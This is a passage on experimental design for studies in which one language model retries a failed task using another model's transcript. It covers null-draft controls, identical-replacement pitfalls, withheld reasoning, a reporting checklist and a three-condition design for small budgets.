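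Unlike a null draft, a transcript from another task has real content that can affect the receiver's answer. It may distract the receiver, which would make the matching transcript look useful by comparison. It may also help by showing a good format or method, which is why Ning and colleagues avoided real drafts from other questions. Running a null draft condition as well helps tell these effects apart. If the matching transcript beats the unrelated one but not the null draft, distraction is a likely explanation.

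A replacement can also turn out to be identical to the original. Li and Li replaced each compiler error with one of similar type and length from another problem. For 37 of DeepSeek-Prover's 137 problems, the two errors were identical, so the prompts were too. Excluding those problems did not change the conclusion, but a researcher who had not checked for them could have missed a real effect.

A transcript may lack some of the model's reasoning because some providers don't release all of it. In their tests on conversations, Ganz and colleagues passed on only the visible text. Such an experiment measures the value of that text, which may leave out dead ends the sender considered and rejected. Senders are also hard to compare if one reveals its reasoning and another doesn't. Adding a condition that removes the reasoning from every transcript lets senders be compared on the same basis, although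 it can't recover what a provider withheld.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a second-attempt experiment should include:

- the main comparison, and whether the researchers chose it before the runs;
- how they selected the failed tasks and checked for broken ones;
- the full prompts and null drafts, with at least one example transcript;
- which reasoning, tool outputs, files and test results the receiver could see;
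- the model versions, reasoning settings and dates of the runs;
- the number of tasks and runs, with gains, losses and a confidence interval for each comparison;
- every comparison they made, and how they corrected for the number;
- attempts, input tokens, output tokens and cost, with and without the sender's work.

### A version for small budgets

A study with a small budget can run three conditions with the same receiver and the same failed tasks: the fresh start, the null draft and the real transcript. Comparing the transcript with the fresh start shows whether to pass the transcript on, and comparing it with the null draft shows whether its content is responsible for any effect. This version can't show whether the sender would have succeeded on another try, unless results from a second run of the sender already exist.

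A comparison of coding agents also has to specify which files each condition starts from. If all three conditions start from the original files, the comparison measures the effect of the transcript alone. If the real system also passes on edited files, the transcript condition can include them, but the comparison then measures the effect of the transcript and the edited files together.

Six hundred receiver runs are enough to test 200 tasks once in each of the three conditions. If the sender has failed only 100 tasks, each task can be run twice in each condition.
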